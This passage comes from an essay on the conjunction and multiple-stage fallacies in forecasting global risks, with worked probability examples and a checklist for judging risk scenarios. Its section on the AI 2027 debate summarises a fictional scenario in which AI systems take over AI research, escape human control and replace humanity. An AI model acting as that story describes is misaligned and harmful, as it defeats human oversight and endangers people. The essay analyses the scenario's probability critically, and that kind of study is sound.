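Yudkowsky thinks people could make the same mistake when they spend money on reducing global risks. They might pay more for diplomacy to prevent China from starting a nanotechnological war than for a defence against nanotechnological attacks from anyone. He considers the general defence more useful, and he ranks measures that protect humanity from any threat, such as colonising space, higher still. He cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot" terrorism and neglecting emergency services that could help in any disaster.

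The conjunction rule supports only part of this argument. It guarantees that the general threat is at least as probable as the specific one, but it does not cover how well each defence works. Suppose an attack by China has a 1% chance and an attack from any source a 3% chance. A treaty that halves the first risk removes 0.5 percentage points, while a shield that stops a tenth of all attacks removes only 0.3. General measures have the advantage of still being able to help when the planners have guessed the wrong threat.

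Detailed reassurances can mislead in the same way. Yudkowsky imagines someone who says that nanotechnological war is no danger because a United Nations commission will develop the technology first, stop it from spreading until a shield exists, and have a shield that can defeat every attack indefinitely. Each added step makes the story more soothing but also adds another way for it to fail. If five independent steps are all necessary and each has an 80% chance of success, the chance that at least one fails is 67%. If any one of the five would be enough, the chance that they all fail is only 0.03%. Judging a reassurance therefore requires knowing whether all of its parts must work or just one.

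Yudkowsky calls human extinction a disjunctive event, because any one of several causes would be enough. He cites earlier work by Tversky and Kahneman, who found that people underestimate the probability of such events and overestimate the probability of conjunctions, in which every event must happen. Seven independent events with a 90% chance each will all happen only 48% of the time. If each has a 10% chance, at least one will happen 52% of the time. A long list of causes will exaggerate the danger if the estimate for each one is a little too high.

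"A massive flood somewhere in North America" is also a disjunctive event, so the students may have underestimated it. Elsewhere in the chapter, Yudkowsky quotes the geographer Robert Kates, who wrote in 1962 that people living on flood plains seemed "very much prisoners of their experience" and could not picture floods that had never occurred. A California earthquake had never caused a flood on that scale, so students whose question did not mention an earthquake had no such disaster to remember.

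## What the result means for scenario forecasts of global risks

A written scenario can partly make up for a lack of experience, because it describes a disaster that its readers have never seen. After reporting the Istanbul results, Tversky and Kahneman say that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help to set bounds on its probability. A defence lawyer's plausible story that someone else committed the murder may give the jury a reason for doubt, even if the story is probably false.

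Tversky and Kahneman object to using scenarios as the main way of assigning probabilities. An analyst can make a scenario more convincing by adding plausible causes and consequences, even though each addition can only lower its probability. Scenarios also favour outcomes that result from one chain of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure.

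Judging global risks by how plausible a scenario sounds can lead people to overestimate or underestimate them. If a catastrophe requires conspirators to carry out a long plan, a well-told scenario will make it seem too likely. But if it only requires a safety system to fail in some way, each scenario will seem far-fetched, and people who judge the danger by any one of them will underestimate it.

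### What is the scenario for?

Suppose an analyst writes a story about a nuclear accident in the United States. A storm cuts the power to a plant, the backup generators flood, and the reactor overheats.

An analyst may offer a scenario only to illustrate how accidents happen. Climate scientists do something similar when they trace how a flood or heatwave might unfold. In *Storylines*, Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018) define a storyline as a physically self-consistent course of events and assign it no probability. The conjunction rule constrains only probabilities, so it doesn't apply to such a storyline. Readers may still conclude that an accident is more likely than they had thought, and they may be right if they had never considered floods.

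If the analyst is instead forecasting that exact sequence of events, the rule applies in full, and the forecast can't be more probable than a storm cutting the power, or than a nuclear accident of any kind. It may still be more useful than a vaguer forecast. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation is less likely to be right than a forecast of 3% to 12%, but it may be more useful to someone making plans. Similarly, a plant manager deciding whether to move the generators needs to know about the flooding.

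Or the story may be one step in estimating the total chance of an accident. If the analyst divides accidents into routes that don't overlap, then:

P(accident) = P(route 1) + P(route 2) + … + P(routes nobody listed)

Under the conjunction rule, no single route to an accident can be more probable than an accident overall. The probability of one scenario is therefore a lower bound on the total. An analyst who believes that the storm story has a 1% chance must give at least 1% to an accident of any kind.

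Loosemore's defence of futurists works if a scenario is an illustration or a list of possible routes, because its details need not all hold, but it doesn't help someone who has forecast one exact path. Many published scenarios don't make clear which kind they are, so a critic who multiplies the probabilities of the details may be attacking a claim the author never made.

### When experts imagine more futures

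Some businesses hire consultants to help them imagine a wider range of futures and what could cause each one, with the aim of making them less overconfident. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried this technique on political experts, who worked through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. He described the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

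The economist Bryan Caplan reports in a summary for Econlib (2006) that the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should when exactly one of the outcomes will happen. Afterwards the experts rated every outcome as more likely, and their probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average. They also raised their estimates for events that did not happen, so their forecasts became less accurate.

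"Foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas, were the most prone to this when working in their own specialism, although they were otherwise the better forecasters. "Hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, were less prone to it because they tended to dismiss odd possibilities.

These results are in one way stronger evidence about experts than the Poland question, where the scenario may have worked as a reminder. An expert reminded of a way Canada could break up can justifiably raise the estimate for a break-up, but must then lower the estimate that the country stays together. A reminder therefore cannot justify raising the estimates for all outcomes at once.

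A total of 158% breaks the rule that the probabilities of separate outcomes must add up to 100%, which is different from the conjunction rule. Support theory predicts this kind of excess because each detailed description brings more evidence to mind. Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would bring the total to 100% and lower a 30% estimate to about 19%. But this assumes the exercise inflated every estimate in the same proportion, and estimates for the more vivid stories may well have been inflated more.

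Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. Its organisers still taught some volunteers to imagine new futures, but warned them against assigning mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

Energy forecasters also have a poor record with scenarios, which M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reviews in *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*. The US Energy Information Administration, for example, repeatedly moved up the year in which it expected China to use more energy than the United States, but China did so even earlier. Morgan argues that forecasters can attach probabilities to ranges of possible futures but not to single paths through them. If a forecast gives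 an exact oil price for every year until 2050, the real price will almost certainly differ from it, but a range of prices for 2050 can have a meaningful probability.

Morgan and David Keith criticised the use of detailed storylines in 2008. Analysts often wrote a few of them, without probabilities, to show how uncertain future energy use and emissions were. Morgan and Keith thought this would probably make people overconfident, because added detail makes a storyline seem more likely and makes it harder to think of other ways to reach the same outcome. They based this on psychological research such as Tversky and Kahneman's. The record of bad energy forecasts fits their argument but doesn't show that storylines caused the errors, since forecasters who used none could have been just as wrong.

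Morgan and Keith worried that people consider too few possible futures, whereas Tetlock's experts considered many and judged each of them too likely. Adding more scenarios would help with the first problem but could make the second worse.

### Six stages to a nomination

People who have learned to distrust detailed stories can make the opposite mistake, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. They list many stages on the way to an outcome, give each a probability, and multiply the probabilities to get a very small number. Yudkowsky originally called this the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", a title Loosemore had used in 2006 for a different argument.

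Yudkowsky's example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage and put his chance of the nomination at 2% (the product is about 1.6%). By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 74%. Silver's 50% for each of the two remaining stages would have implied only 25%.

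Trump's nomination alone doesn't show that Silver was wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence that he was. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages by what he thought of Trump in 2015, instead of asking what he would think of a candidate who had already won the earlier ones. He adds that making this adjustment is hard even for someone who knows the rule, because imagining a surprise changes people's minds much less than seeing one.

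However, raising the combined probability of the last two stages from 25% to 74% would have increased Silver's original estimate only to 4.6%, because most of his pessimism was about the first four stages.

The effect is larger if success at each stage makes success at the next more likely. In the table, both forecasters give an imaginary candidate a 50% chance at the first stage. One keeps that estimate for every stage, and the other raises it after each success.

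| Stage | Constant estimate | Chance of getting this far | Estimate given earlier successes | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 70% | 21% |
| 4 | 50% | 6.3% | 80% | 16.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 3.1% | 85% | 14.3% |
| 6 | 50% | 1.6% | 90% | 12.9% |

Now suppose that a candidate who fails at one of these stages still has a 10% chance of winning, because the other candidates could split the vote and the party could turn back to this one. This second route adds 8.7 percentage points (10% of the remaining 87.1%), for a total of about 22%, nearly fourteen times the original estimate. Yudkowsky doesn't think leaving out such routes mattered much in Silver's forecast, but he says he has often seen people do it.

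He also points out that people tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale. If each of six stages really has a 95% chance and someone cautiously says 80%, the combined probability falls from 74% to 26%. Splitting stages can also lower the total. If a forecaster splits a 50% stage into two equally likely steps, each step needs a probability of about 71% to keep the total unchanged, and giving each 50% cuts the total by half. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages.

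Checking an estimate against the conjunction rule won't reveal this mistake. An estimate of 1.6% for six stages at 50% each obeys the rule, but so would an estimate of one in a billion. The rule sets only a maximum for the probability of a combination, since two events that each have a 50% chance may never happen together.

Yudkowsky's most extreme example was a set of estimates by Jeff Kaufman for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman replied that each estimate assumed the earlier steps had gone well. He had included only one route because he thought it was far more likely than the others, and he wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. Multiplying his conditional estimates was correct if they were sound and no important route was missing.

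The first of these conditions is hard to meet with about 30 separate estimates. One commenter calculated that Kaufman gave the freezing and storage about a 3% chance of going well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival. A forecaster would have to consider such explanations for each estimate.

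In another comment quoted in the same discussion, someone who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into stages "all the time" and that nobody considered the method inaccurate. This is one person's memory, without any scores, but it is a reason not to treat multiplying the probabilities of stages as always a mistake.

Experiments before 1983 had also found that people usually give a combination of events a higher probability than they would get by multiplying their own estimates for each event. So when the product of the estimates for a scenario's stages seems too low, the forecaster's impression of the whole scenario may have been too high. Multiplying can't show whether that impression or the estimates for the stages were wrong.

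### The argument over AI 2027

Both mistakes came up in the debate over *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more AI research. In the darker of the story's two endings, AI has replaced humanity by 2035 and keeps some human-like creatures in office-like surroundings to admire its work.

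In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared the story's effect to the Linda problem, arguing that people love vivid scenarios but are bad at judging how likely they are. He objected that the scenario gave no probabilities for other futures. He then supposed that its darker ending depended on eight developments, each with a 5% chance, and treated them as independent "for simplicity". Multiplying those chances gives about 4 in 100 billion, and Marcus concluded that the chance of such an ending within a decade was "indistinguishable from zero".

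Marcus is right that the exact story is very unlikely, but so is any equally detailed story, including one in which AI progress stalls. The authors called their scenario a "best guess", and a best guess can be the most likely single path and still have a tiny probability. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, but its chance is 0.6%.

Ten heads would also misrepresent what usually happens, since a typical run includes about four tails. A reader of *AI 2027* similarly criticized its path as unrealistically smooth. Wars, tariffs and scandals can delay AI by more than lucky breaks can speed it up, but adding any particular war would have made the scenario less likely.

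Marcus offered 5% as a generous figure for each development, but multiplying these figures is the weak part of his argument because the developments are closely connected. If AI systems did become great at AI research on the scenario's schedule, that would be a good reason to expect the next advance sooner. Suppose the first development has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The product is then about 0.04%, which is still small but ten million times Marcus's result.

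Marcus also moves between two claims. In some places he argues that if one step is late, everything after it will be late, and in others that if any step doesn't happen, the whole scenario fails. A delay would make the published dates wrong without preventing the outcome. Marcus says he can't promise that human-level AI won't arrive within ten years, so he is partly disputing the schedule.

His argument from the authors' own appendix is more convincing. The appendix has three forecasts of when AI will surpass human programmers, and only one gives even a 50% chance of this happening by 2027. Anyone who accepts that forecast can give the whole scenario at most a 50% chance, and much less once they count everything else that has to happen on time.

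In another discussion of *AI 2027*, commenters argued about a paper that had multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for advanced AI and reached a far lower probability. One commenter called this the multiple-stage fallacy. Another replied that each estimate in the paper already assumed the earlier steps had happened, so the disagreement was over whether the estimates were too low. One of the paper's authors had already said he knew about the fallacy when he wrote it. Another comment said that the results of such models mostly reflect their authors' intuitions, for instance about whether a problem will take years or decades to solve. This applies both to a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027 and to a calculation that almost rules it out.

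Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* recommends reading it both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction. Marcus's objections are strongest against the first reading. An estimate of how likely AI is to escape human control would also need to cover other companies, later dates and different causes. Neither the story nor the probability Marcus gets by multiplying its steps together covers these.

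### Checking a risk scenario

A reader can guard against both mistakes with a short check, which works best before the story has had a chance to become an anchor:

1. Estimate the broad outcome, with a date and a clear threshold.
2. List other routes to it, and leave some probability for routes that nobody has thought of.
3. Estimate each route and each detailed story, and make sure that no estimate is higher than the estimate for the broader event that contains it.

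Suppose a reader gives an 8% chance that a pandemic will kill 100 million people before 2050. The reader then estimates the chance that the first such pandemic will happen by then and have a particular origin, giving 5% to a natural origin, 2% to a laboratory accident and 3% to a deliberate attack. Each figure is below 8%, but they add up to 10%, and the first such pandemic can have only one of these origins. The reader has to lower at least one of the three figures or raise the 8%.

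Raising the total is reasonable if the reader had forgotten about laboratory accidents. The chance of no such pandemic must then fall from 92% to 90%, or lower if the reader also allows for unlisted routes. Tetlock's experts failed to make this kind of adjustment. A scenario in which one particular group releases one particular virus can be no more likely than the 3% given to all deliberate attacks, however well the author tells it.

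If the reader then divides the deliberate attack into stages and gets 0.01%, the gap between that and 3% needs an explanation. The probabilities assigned to the stages may be too low, or the stages may describe only one of many ways to carry out an attack. The 3% may also be too high because it came from a frightening story.

The check covers only the events that someone thinks to compare. Tversky and Kahneman note that even a sophisticated judge would find it very hard to ensure that no narrower version of an event seems more probable than the event itself. Estimates can also pass the check and still be far too high or too low, so the first figure needs its own evidence, such as how often pandemics on that scale have happened.
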